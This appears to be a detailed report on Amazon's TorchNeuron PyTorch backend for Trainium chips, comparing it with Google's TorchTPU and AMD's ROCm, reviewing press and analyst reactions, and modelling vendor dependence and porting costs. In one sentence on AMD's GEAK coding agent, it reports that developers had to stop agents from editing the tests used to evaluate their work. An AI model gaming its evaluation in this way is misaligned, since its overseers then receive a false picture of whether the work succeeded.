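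AMD remains weaker than Nvidia when a model runs across many servers. Large companies often process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, because processing prompts needs more arithmetic and generating answers needs more memory bandwidth. They also spread a model's experts over dozens of chips. Nvidia's users have had open software for this combination since early 2024, while AMD's first public recipes appeared in January 2026. By July, splitting the work let AMD chips running DeepSeek-R1 produce two to three times as much output at the same speed per user. For other models, it often helped little or slowed them down.

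The same SemiAnalysis team once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but in July it saw "a great chance of success" if AMD could produce its new servers reliably and give its engineers enough test machines. The team knows the software well because it reports more bugs to AMD than anyone else, but it has also written fixes for AMD's serving software and is not a completely detached judge. Its July figures cover serving, and there is no equally detailed public update of its 2024 training tests, so a company that wants to train on AMD chips should run its own trial on the stable release.

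### Who is buying, and what they run

Anthropic has announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD chips. Microsoft bought the MI300X but skipped the next two generations, partly because of poor software, and now plans to install the MI455X. OpenAI and Meta are also large customers. AMD said in July that Helios, its server system for the MI455X, would ship within months and that OpenAI planned to deploy it (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). The same week, SemiAnalysis described a slow start to production, with reliability problems in the wiring that connects the 72 chips in each rack.

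These companies have not said publicly how much of this work will run through PyTorch. The evidence is best for Meta. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that there were numerous bugs on AMD chips in the parts of PyTorch that Meta didn't use often, which implies that Meta was already running PyTorch on them. Much of Meta's MI455X order is for a version with half the computing silicon, intended for recommendation models. Anthropic moved its internal software for running Claude to AMD chips, and that software may use PyTorch very little.

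The orders are also weaker evidence about the software than their size suggests. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta its own shares, which SemiAnalysis estimates could be worth up to about 105% of what the two companies pay for the chips. They would receive the full amount only if they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600. A buyer with such an offer can afford to spend heavily on fixing software, unlike a small company that pays full price.

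Smaller companies can rent AMD GPUs from cloud providers such as TensorWave, whose *PyTorch Quickstart* says that code with `torch.device("cuda")` works without changes. Few providers used to offer AMD GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* found that scarce supply had raised AMD rents so much that Nvidia always gave better value on rentals of under six months. That comparison predates the MI455X, so prices may have changed.

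### TorchNeuron, TorchTPU and ROCm side by side

| | TorchNeuron (Amazon) | TorchTPU (Google) | ROCm (AMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device name | "neuron" | "tpu" | "cuda" |
| Changes to ordinary code | Device name, compiler backend, fixed input sizes | Device name, compiler backend | Often none |
| Eager mode | Compiles each operator on first use; optional fusion | Compiles each operator on first use; optional fusion | Uses finished kernels, as on Nvidia GPUs |
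| `torch.compile` | Amazon's graph compiler | Google's XLA | TorchInductor and Triton |
| Existing CUDA kernels | Rewrite | Rewrite | Translate, test and retune |
| Kernel language | NKI | Pallas, Helion | HIP, Triton |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, but not for the graph compiler | Open source, but part of the TPU compiler has been closed | Open source, including the compiler and most kernels |
| Release status | Public beta, October 2026 | Version 0.2.0, October 2026 | Version 10.2.0, November 2026 |
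| Access to hardware | Rent from AWS | Rent from Google Cloud | Buy, or rent from several clouds |

The differences in the first two rows matter little to a team that writes only standard PyTorch. Changing a device name takes minutes, and all three options then require the same accuracy and speed tests. ROCm's larger advantage for such a team is that it can handle inputs of varying length without padding or a separate compiled program for each size.

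The row on CUDA kernels matters far more to a company that has written its own. Suppose it has 40 kernels, of which 30 are simple and combine a few operations. On AMD, the hipify tools might convert those 30 in a day, so the engineers could concentrate on the ten that use PTX or Nvidia's matrix units. On Trainium, the engineers would have to restructure all 40, except any that Amazon's library already replaces.

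ROCm also runs on some of AMD's graphics cards and laptop processors, so a student can learn HIP on a home computer, as many engineers learned CUDA, and later use the same skills on a data-centre chip. Trainium and TPU developers mostly have to learn on rented machines.

To get these advantages, AMD has to follow Nvidia's design. Its RCCL library began as a copy of Nvidia's NCCL, and ROCm 10.0 brought it up to date with a newer version of NCCL. AMD describes its work on communication libraries as a push to close gaps with Nvidia's. Each time Nvidia reorganises such a library, AMD has to adapt its copy, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it would not help AMD adjust to a planned reorganisation of NCCL. Nvidia has been more open with NIXL, its library for moving stored context between servers, and accepted AMD's code for it in June 2026.

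AMD now follows Nvidia in hardware too. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, which removes the group-size errors described above, and has a unit for moving data that SemiAnalysis calls almost identical to one in Nvidia's H100 generation. CUDA kernels should be easier to port to it. But the H100 generation dates from 2022, and Nvidia has since added features that the MI455X lacks. The new design also differs so much from the MI355X that AMD has to rewrite and retest many of its own kernels, so some of the porting work has moved from customers to AMD.

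Amazon and Google don't have to design their chips like GPUs. This may help make the chips cheaper, but it means someone has to rewrite the kernels.

AI coding agents could make AMD's resemblance to CUDA less valuable by making such rewrites easier. AMD is investing in these agents itself. Its agent GEAK made one model on the MI355X about 22% faster by rewriting a matrix calculation, though GEAK's developers also had to stop agents from editing the tests used to evaluate their work. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's software for running its models working on AMD hardware. It is unclear how much of that speed came from Claude and how much from HIP's similarity to CUDA. Using Claude to move the same software to Trainium would help separate the two effects.

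## How did developers and analysts react to the release?

Most early reaction was to Amazon's announcement, because few people had used TorchNeuron. Reuters and GeekWire published their stories on 19 October 2026, a day before Amazon released the source code. People who had run the software mostly liked it, but many of them were Amazon's customers or partners.

### How the press described it

Journalists generally presented the release as an attack on Nvidia. In the Reuters story *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language*, Nellis (2026) wrote that Amazon was trying to erode the advantage behind Nvidia's dominance. Bishop (2026) presented the release similarly in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, published by the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. In *Avec TorchNeuron, Amazon ouvre une brèche dans la forteresse logicielle de NVIDIA*,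 on the French site Clubic, Boero (2026) wrote of a breach in Nvidia's software fortress.

Others were more careful. Woollacott wrote that Amazon's long-term aim appeared to be an easy alternative to CUDA. Cheng described a way to lower the barriers to adopting new hardware and give customers more choice.

Colin Brace, the vice-president in charge of software at Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, told Nellis that Amazon wanted to reduce the number of steps developers must take to try its chips, a smaller goal than most of the headlines described. Achieving that may have little effect on Nvidia, because a team can try Trainium for a week and keep all its Nvidia GPUs. Brace also said that switching can bring steep cost savings, but the story gives no figure, and he has an interest in selling the chips.

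The press stated some of Amazon's claims more strongly than Amazon did. Nellis opens by saying that PyTorch code runs "without modification", but mentions a configuration change in the next paragraph. Amazon said that 85% of AI researchers and developers write in PyTorch. A Ukrainian report, *Amazon робить потужний крок проти Nvidia за допомогою нового інструменту розробки TorchNeuron* (Сизов, 2026), changed this to 85% of AI programs. The two figures could differ widely, since some developers may write many more programs than others.

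Sizov also pointed out that Amazon was not the first, since PyTorch users can already move their programs to AMD's GPUs or even Apple's chips with a simple configuration change. Brace answered by email that startups on Trainium also get the rest of Amazon's cloud, and contrasted this with betting on a supplier that offers only computing power. Amazon was aiming at smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, many of which depend on Nvidia's hardware.

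Investors could learn little from the launch about the risk to Nvidia's earnings. The Reuters story gives the number of early customers but no chip orders, revenue or forecast. Nvidia's share price that day would not have shown the risk either, because a rise or fall could have had many causes. A market headline beside the story reported that AI stocks were rebounding ahead of company earnings.

### Meta's endorsement

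Jana van Greunen, Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, gave the most prominent outside endorsement. She said in Simpson's launch post on PyTorch's website that "developers should have a consistent experience across hardware platforms", and that native support for Trainium lets researchers experiment with the eager mode and distributed tools they already know.

Van Greunen knows PyTorch as well as almost anyone, but her statement is about a principle. She didn't give a test result or say that Meta uses TorchNeuron. She had also promoted TorchTPU, which Meta helped Google build and says it uses in production. That use is much stronger evidence of TorchTPU's quality than her statement is of TorchNeuron's.

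Meta gains from every new backend, because more usable chips give it more suppliers to bargain with. It is also a large Amazon customer, with a multibillion-dollar deal to use Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processor, according to a GeekWire report linked in Bishop's article. Meta would therefore have had reason to welcome TorchNeuron even if the first version was poor, though this doesn't make its endorsement insincere.

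### Hugging Face's experience

For years, Hugging Face maintained Optimum Neuron, with its own model classes and training tools, to hide the difficulties of the older XLA-based software. According to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*, Hugging Face said that the old approach forced developers to think like a compiler. It now tells Trainium users to use its standard libraries instead of Optimum Neuron.

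This advice is more convincing than praise because Hugging Face is steering users away from software it spent years building. However, the change also saves Hugging Face the work of maintaining a second version of its tools, even if it inconveniences some users.

Hugging Face is also Amazon's partner. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Trainium3でLTX-2.5動画音声生成を実証* (2026) quotes David Corvoysier, the engineer behind Hugging Face's video project, who thanked the partnership for a month's access to a Trainium3 server. The public lookup page he introduced in October shows whether popular models run unmodified, and it is hosted under Amazon's Neuron account on Hugging Face. By default, it shows models that the team chose from the most downloaded and trending ones. Developers can check the results with the scripts provided, so the partnership is less of a concern here than it is for a testimonial.

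The video project is the most detailed account of what happened after a model first ran. oaoage's *LTX-2.5* (2026), a Japanese summary of Corvoysier's post, gives these figures for a ten-second clip with sound:

| | First working version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 960 × 544 | 2048 × 1024 |
| Time to make the clip | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 22 to 23 seconds, after loading the model |

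The final version was about 14 times as fast and produced four times as many pixels, a nearly 60-fold improvement per pixel. The team cut the time spent on the server's ordinary processor from about 280 seconds to 8, and the time spent decoding the finished video from 357 seconds to 1.6. These figures must come from different tests, because the 357-second decoding time alone is longer than the whole first run in the table. The team more than halved the memory used per core, from 23 GiB to about 10.

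Corvoysier compared the result with the paid online service for LTX, which took 23.7 seconds to make a ten-second clip of nearly the same size. This suggests that the final version was fast enough to be useful. The comparison doesn't show which chip is faster, because the summary doesn't specify the service's hardware and the service's time may include waiting and data transfer. The Trainium version ran on 32 of the server's 64 cores.

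The first column may be more informative for developers than the second. As Amazon promised, the model ran on Trainium before the team had optimised it, but that first version was far too slow for most uses. Other developers can now start from the team's published code, though those with a different model might start closer to the first version.

### The analysts

Two groups of analysts wrote detailed assessments in the first week, with different emphases. Chen and Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had used the software for a couple of weeks. They called Amazon's move to native PyTorch a "major course correction" and predicted it would "meaningfully broaden Trainium3 adoption".

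They based this prediction on the faults of the old software. PyTorch/XLA did not support PyTorch's own tools for distributed training, so researchers had to relearn how to write a training loop. They wrote that adding XLA's special commands throughout a research codebase had been a "massive turnoff". They also thought the software was improving quickly, partly because Amazon's engineers use AI coding agents.

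SemiAnalysis sells research subscriptions and has worked with several chipmakers on their software. Its engineers can therefore compare Amazon's work with that of other chipmakers, but they are also part of the industry they cover.

Frontier, which writes for chief information officers, was more doubtful. It called TorchNeuron "a practical advance, not simply a cloud chip marketing campaign", but argued that the costliest ties to Nvidia lie below and around the model's code, in custom kernels, serving software, choices of number format, tests, and experience with how a particular group of GPUs behaves. It warned that a company that assumes familiar PyTorch code is fully portable will discover in production that it isn't.

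Frontier published its analysis on 20 October. It relied on Amazon's announcements and release notes and reported no tests of its own, so it could identify documented gaps, such as missing operators, but not how often they affect real programs. Frontier has no obvious stake in either company's chips, but it advises CIOs, which gives it some reason to stress the risks of a new product.

It also rated how well different kinds of work would move to Trainium. The last column adds evidence from the launch and the weeks after it.

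| Existing work | Frontier's rating | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch training or supported inference | Promising | Chen and Patel had a "great" experience but met bugs |
| Hugging Face models | Improving rapidly | Corvoysier's team made a video model about 14 times as fast |
| Training across many chips | Plausible | Chen and Patel used TorchTitan but published no training speeds |
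| Custom CUDA or Triton kernels | Significant porting risk | Cartesia was still writing Trainium kernels at launch |
| Sparse data, changing input sizes or unsupported quantisation | Beta blocker | Padding helps with changing sizes but not with sparse data |

The evidence so far fits Frontier's ratings fairly well. Frontier may even have been cautious in its rating for Hugging Face models, since Corvoysier's lookup page appeared only three days later.

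### Ordinary developers

Few developers outside Amazon, its customers and its partners appear to have published results from TorchNeuron. In the most detailed forum post, on the Korean PyTorch forum, 박정환 compared Hugging Face's post, the launch post, AWS's documentation and the release notes, and noted where they disagreed. He said he had not run the software on a Trainium server.

박정환 reminded teams that TorchNeuron doesn't support Amazon's older servers and still works better with fixed input sizes, which is why Hugging Face's examples use padding, fixed image sizes or a static cache. He also saw the release as part of a trend of chipmakers registering their chips as PyTorch devices instead of building separate frameworks.

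The published results are hard to generalise from because there are few independent reports. Amazon chose which customers to name at the launch, and teams that give up quickly rarely write about it. The shortage of reports is not evidence that the software works badly, since Amazon had offered the public beta for less than seven weeks by early December, and anyone who wants to test it must rent a server.

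Interest in articles about Trainium is weak evidence that developers use it. Corvoysier's lookup post received about 20 upvotes, and Chen and Patel's article received about 184 likes. GitHub stars are also weak evidence, because a developer can star a project without installing it. Bug reports from unfamiliar users would be better evidence, since people usually find bugs by running their own code.

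### Is PyTorch support the main barrier?

The main disagreement is about what had kept developers away from Trainium. Supporters of the release argue that most developers work in PyTorch, so a backend that accepts ordinary PyTorch code removes the largest obstacle. Sceptics agree that it removes an obstacle, but think kernels, tools and reliability are the harder problems.

Amazon supported its case with the 85% figure, its count of more than 30 early customers, and a training script that ran on both kinds of chip. Chen and Patel added their own trial and described how XLA had discouraged researchers. This is good evidence that the old software was a serious barrier, but weaker evidence that it was the largest one, because those researchers might have met other obstacles after getting past XLA.

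The sceptics' best documentary evidence comes from Amazon. Frontier pointed to the roughly 39,000 test outcomes that Amazon had excluded. It also argued that a successful trial in a notebook doesn't establish acceptable speed in production. The LTX-2.5 project later provided a good example of this gap between working code and production speed, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent.

AMD's history also supports the sceptics. In 2024 many PyTorch programs already ran on its GPUs without edits, but bugs and slow kernels still gave Nvidia a clear advantage. If easy PyTorch support were enough, AMD should have gained more from it. On 22 October, Amazon Science said that its evaluation process and improvements to the runtime help models run "efficiently and reliably", which directly addresses the sceptics' concern.

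Evidence from the following weeks supports parts of both arguments. Popular models run without edits, as Corvoysier's page shows, and Amazon's benchmark results in late November showed that running a well-tuned model on its chips can be competitive with Nvidia's GB300 on cost. But the published successes generally involved specialists. Deepgram worked with AWS for several months, and Hugging Face had engineers who already knew Trainium. These teams could keep much of their PyTorch code but still needed time and expertise to make it fast.

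The two sides also have different developers in mind. Chen and Patel wrote that the new backend is for "everyone who isn't a frontier-lab kernel engineer". That describes most PyTorch users, and they have the most to gain. But the few companies that buy the most chips employ kernel engineers, and Anthropic was already running models on Trainium with its own kernels before TorchNeuron was public. Amazon could therefore win many new users without reducing Nvidia's sales much, at least at first.

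Reports from teams that move their own models without Amazon's help would do the most to settle the disagreement. They would need to record how long the first correct run took, how much longer it took to reach an acceptable speed, and whether the program still worked after the next Neuron update. If getting from a correct run to an acceptable speed usually takes days, the supporters are largely right about ordinary developers. If it takes months, as it did for Deepgram, most small teams will probably stay with Nvidia unless the savings are large.

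## Would moving to Trainium replace dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Amazon?

A company that moves to Trainium can keep its code largely free of Amazon's technology, but it can get the chips only from Amazon. CUDA ties code to Nvidia's chips, but customers can buy those chips or rent them from many competing firms, including Google Cloud, CoreWeave and AWS. Moving to Trainium can therefore make a company's code less tied to one vendor's chips while making the company more dependent on a single supplier.

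### What a company can take back to Nvidia

A program that uses standard operators and detects its own chip can return to Nvidia GPUs without edits. `torch.compile` needs a different compiler on each chip, but the program can choose that too:

```python
device = torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()
backend = "neuron" if device.type == "neuron" else "inductor"
net = torch.compile(net.to(device), backend=backend)
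```

On an Nvidia machine, this code selects TorchInductor. The trained parameters are just as portable, because PyTorch can save them on one kind of chip and load them on another. Work that makes a program faster on Trainium is less portable.

| Work done for Trainium | On a return to Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|
| Padding and static caches | Still work, but may waste computing time |
| Compiled NEFF files | Useless, so PyTorch compiles the model again |
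| Division of a model among cores | Needs a new plan |
| NKI kernels | Need a rewrite |
| Links to AWS services such as Bedrock | Need a substitute or a continued AWS contract |

A team can remain able to switch chips by writing a plain PyTorch version of every NKI kernel. For example, the earlier kernel that averaged two matrices is equivalent to `(x + y) * 0.5`. The PyTorch version is slower but runs on any chip, and the team needs it anyway to check the kernel's results. The team also has to keep testing the program on both kinds of chip, or new features may come to depend on one of them without anyone noticing.

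Portable code helps protect a customer from price rises even if the customer never leaves Trainium. Suppose a company pays $625,000 a year for Trainium instead of $1 million for GPUs. If it can return to GPUs at no cost, Amazon can raise the rent by up to 60% before GPUs become cheaper. If returning would require $450,000 of rewriting, spread over two years, the company would stay until its annual Trainium bill reached $1.225 million, almost double the original.

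Amazon's other cloud services can make a customer more dependent on Amazon than the chip does. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers put their applications and data in AWS, run AI models close to the data, and then buy more computing, storage and networking. Renting Trainium adds little to this dependence for a company whose data is already in AWS, but much more for one that opens an AWS account just to use the chip.

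### Where customers can get Trainium

AWS rents out Trainium by the hour or on longer contracts. Its Trainium3 servers have been generally available since December 2025 (Jander, *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*). A newer system, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip for generating text quickly, is available only in a limited preview (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium4 is due in 2027.

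AWS can also install Trainium in a customer's own building through a service called AI Factories. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS deploys and operates the equipment (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). This helps banks and governments that must keep data on their own premises, but they still depend on AWS to run the system.

A company that moves to Trainium may have trouble getting enough capacity. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes Jassy as saying that 2026 was sold out, 2027 was largely sold out and "a good chunk" of 2028 was sold too. He was talking about AWS as a whole, and he said it always keeps some capacity for customers who rent on demand. Even so, a company would be safer securing the chips before it pays engineers to move a program to them. Nvidia's GPUs are also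 scarce, but a customer that one cloud company turns away can try another.

### What came of the talks on outside sales

On 18 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was in early talks to sell Trainium to data centres outside AWS. In Paris, Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on chips and AI models, confirmed the talks but named no customers. According to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), he said demand for locally controlled computing was growing outside the United States. IT之家's *亚马逊AI主管：已就向外部出售实体Trainium芯片进行商谈* (2026) reports that he also called Trainium3 "basically sold out" and did not expect outside sales to hurt AWS's cloud business.

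The talks have led to a plan but no announced sale. Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, reports that in July Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling the chips outside AWS. On 29 October he told investors that sales would start in late 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, notes that Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Xie and colleagues say the plan covers Trainium3, but by late 2027 buyers may prefer Trainium4.

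TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that by late November, Amazon's engineers were testing Trainium in data centres that AWS had not built and with different networking equipment. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell complete systems rather than separate chips. TechSpot also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200, though Amazon could charge outside buyers a quite different price.

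Outside sales would give customers more choice if other cloud companies bought Trainium systems and rented them out. A company that bought its own system would also avoid rent increases. But all of these companies would still depend on Amazon for new chips and for updates to the graph compiler, which Amazon has not made open source. Future supply would also be uncertain. Jassy said Amazon would review the balance between renting and selling "probably every year", and Amazon has to compete with other chip designers for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

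### Why low-level work paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's experience shows what a customer can gain by letting its code depend more on Trainium. The company tried the first Trainium chip soon after it was founded in 2021, long before Amazon had a native PyTorch backend. In Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment* (2025), Amazon's Gadi Hutt recalls lending Anthropic a chip for a weekend, during which an Anthropic employee found a flaw in Amazon's compiler that was slowing the chip down.

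Anthropic's Tom Brown told Semafor that the company had hired engineers who could work out the basic commands that control Nvidia's GPUs, known as the instruction set. Nvidia tries to hide these details from competitors, which Brown called "really annoying". Amazon agreed to disclose Trainium's instruction set, and Brown said this was a key benefit of switching to Trainium2. With that information, Anthropic's engineers could control the hardware directly instead of relying on Amazon's compiler.

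Brown called designing for more than one kind of chip "a huge cost" that a company pays upfront and then benefits from. Anthropic could spread this cost over a large amount of computing. By mid-2026 it was running Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to Erlichman, and it has reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years.

At that scale, even small performance gains save a lot of money. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Bloomberg that Anthropic and OpenAI would work hard to get "the last 5%" of performance from the hardware. If Anthropic spent $10 billion a year on Trainium and got 5% more output per dollar, it could do the same work for about $480 million less. With the same gain, a company spending $1 million a year would save about $48,000, roughly the cost of one engineer for two months.

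Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's choice of Trainium reflects more than its judgement of the chip. Two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the investment and the chip agreement were separate, but Anthropic still had unusually close access to Amazon's engineers. Anthropic runs models on Google's and Nvidia's chips too, so it can move some work elsewhere. Its long-term spending pledge may now tie it to Amazon more firmly than its Trainium kernels do.

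### When a smaller company would break even

A mid-sized company has less to gain from low-level work, but may not need any. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on GPUs and could save 37.5% on Trainium, the figure implied by Deepgram's report of 60% more audio per dollar. Three engineers who each cost $300,000 a year spend six months moving and tuning its programs, for a total of $450,000. The time needed to recover this cost is:

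```
months to repay = 12 * porting cost / (yearly bill * saving)
                = 12 * 450,000 / (1,000,000 * 0.375)
                = 14.4
```

The result depends heavily on both the saving and the cost of the move. The table keeps the yearly bill at $1 million.

| Saving | $50,000 to move | $450,000 to move | $900,000 to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 54 months | 108 months |
| 25% | 2.4 months | 22 months | 43 months |
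| 37.5% | 1.6 months | 14 months | 29 months |

A company with standard PyTorch code and a model that already runs on Trainium might be close to the first column. One engineer would then need about two months to test and tune the program, and the move would pay off within a year even if it saved just 10%. A company with many custom CUDA kernels might be closer to the last column. It should probably stay with Nvidia unless it expects a large saving or its computing bill is growing quickly.

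The formula leaves out the cost of upkeep. If testing on two kinds of chip and keeping up with Neuron releases costs $100,000 a year, the move in the central example takes almost 20 months to pay off instead of 14. With a 10% saving, upkeep cancels out the whole benefit, so the company never recovers the cost of moving. The savings also start only when the company stops paying for the GPUs, so moving before a two-year GPU contract ends could leave it paying for both kinds of chip.

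Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, falls somewhere between these examples. TechSpot reports that the company began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from AI agents and a few Amazon employees. Co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen said "we have the playbook" now, so later models may take less work. Reactor still does most of its computing on Nvidia hardware, which limits its dependence on Amazon but also means it saves money on only part of its computing bill.

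For companies like these, TorchNeuron can decide whether the move pays off at all, because it lowers the porting cost.

### What Amazon wants from its chips

"We're not trying to replace Nvidia," Diamant told Erlichman. He compared Amazon to an "everything store" that would offer both companies' chips for many years. Amazon's purchases support this. In August 2026 it announced plans to install two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of the more than one million it had already planned, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*.

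Amazon can profit from Trainium without taking many customers from Nvidia, because it avoids paying another chipmaker's profit margin when it uses its own chip. Jassy has told shareholders that Trainium could save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. Amazon can get some of this saving without developers changing anything. A customer who uses a model through Bedrock sends text and receives an answer, and Amazon can choose which chip runs the model.

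Radar Digital's *Amazon prepares sale of Trainium chips to rival Nvidia* (2026) reports that a large share of AWS's installed Trainium chips serve Anthropic, OpenAI and Bedrock. Attracting smaller companies would make Amazon less dependent on a few very large customers, which may be why it is making Trainium easier to use even though it can already rent out nearly all its capacity.

Jassy said that Amazon can earn more revenue and cash from a chip by renting it out for five or six years than by selling it, though a sale brings in money sooner. Quick payment is attractive because Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated in the year before his October statement. Renting also gives AWS a chance to sell the customer other services.

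Annapurna Labs, the unit that designs the chips, may see the choice differently. Since a reorganisation in December 2025, it has belonged to a division that reports to Jassy rather than to the head of AWS, and Xie and colleagues say its profits and losses are now separate from AWS's. It could therefore benefit from selling Trainium to AWS's competitors. Customers would gain most if Amazon gave Annapurna enough freedom and chips to do so.

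### How Nvidia is responding

Nvidia has publicly emphasised its partnership with Amazon. In the August announcement, reported in IT168's *亚马逊云科技和英伟达扩大战略合作，共建下一代AI基础设施* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the two companies had built one of the great growth engines of the AI era. He can be friendly because Amazon's chip business is much smaller than Nvidia's. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in one quarter, about 14 times the quarterly pace of Amazon's Trainium and Graviton business, which brings in just over $25 billion a year.

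Nvidia also stands to earn money from Trainium. Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast connections between processors. Amazon and Nvidia plan to combine Trainium chips and GPUs in a common rack design, and Annapurna will work with Nvidia on custom memory for Trainium. Nvidia claims this memory has 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, according to 财联社's *亚马逊将加购200万块英伟达GPU 黄仁勋称需求超所有预测* (2026).

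A customer could thus leave CUDA and still use Nvidia technology inside a Trainium server. That would not tie the customer's PyTorch code to Nvidia, because these parts work below the level of the program. But Amazon would depend on Nvidia for part of its alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Jander reports that Trainium4 will also support UALink, a rival connection standard, in Amazon's own servers, so Amazon has another option.

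Nvidia is making CUDA easier to use. It designed CUDA Tile, a tile-based way of writing kernels, so that the same kernel can run on later generations of its GPUs, which reduces the work of staying with Nvidia.

Nvidia's yearly chip releases can also delay the break-even point. A company that needs 14 months to recover its porting cost will probably see at least one new generation of Nvidia GPUs before then. If the new GPUs reduce the cost of its work by 25%, the GPU bill in the example falls from $1 million to $750,000. Trainium at $625,000 then saves only $125,000 a year, and recovering the $450,000 would take more than three and a half years at that rate. Amazon can respond with lower prices or a better chip, but its customer has to pay for the move before knowing whether Amazon will do so.
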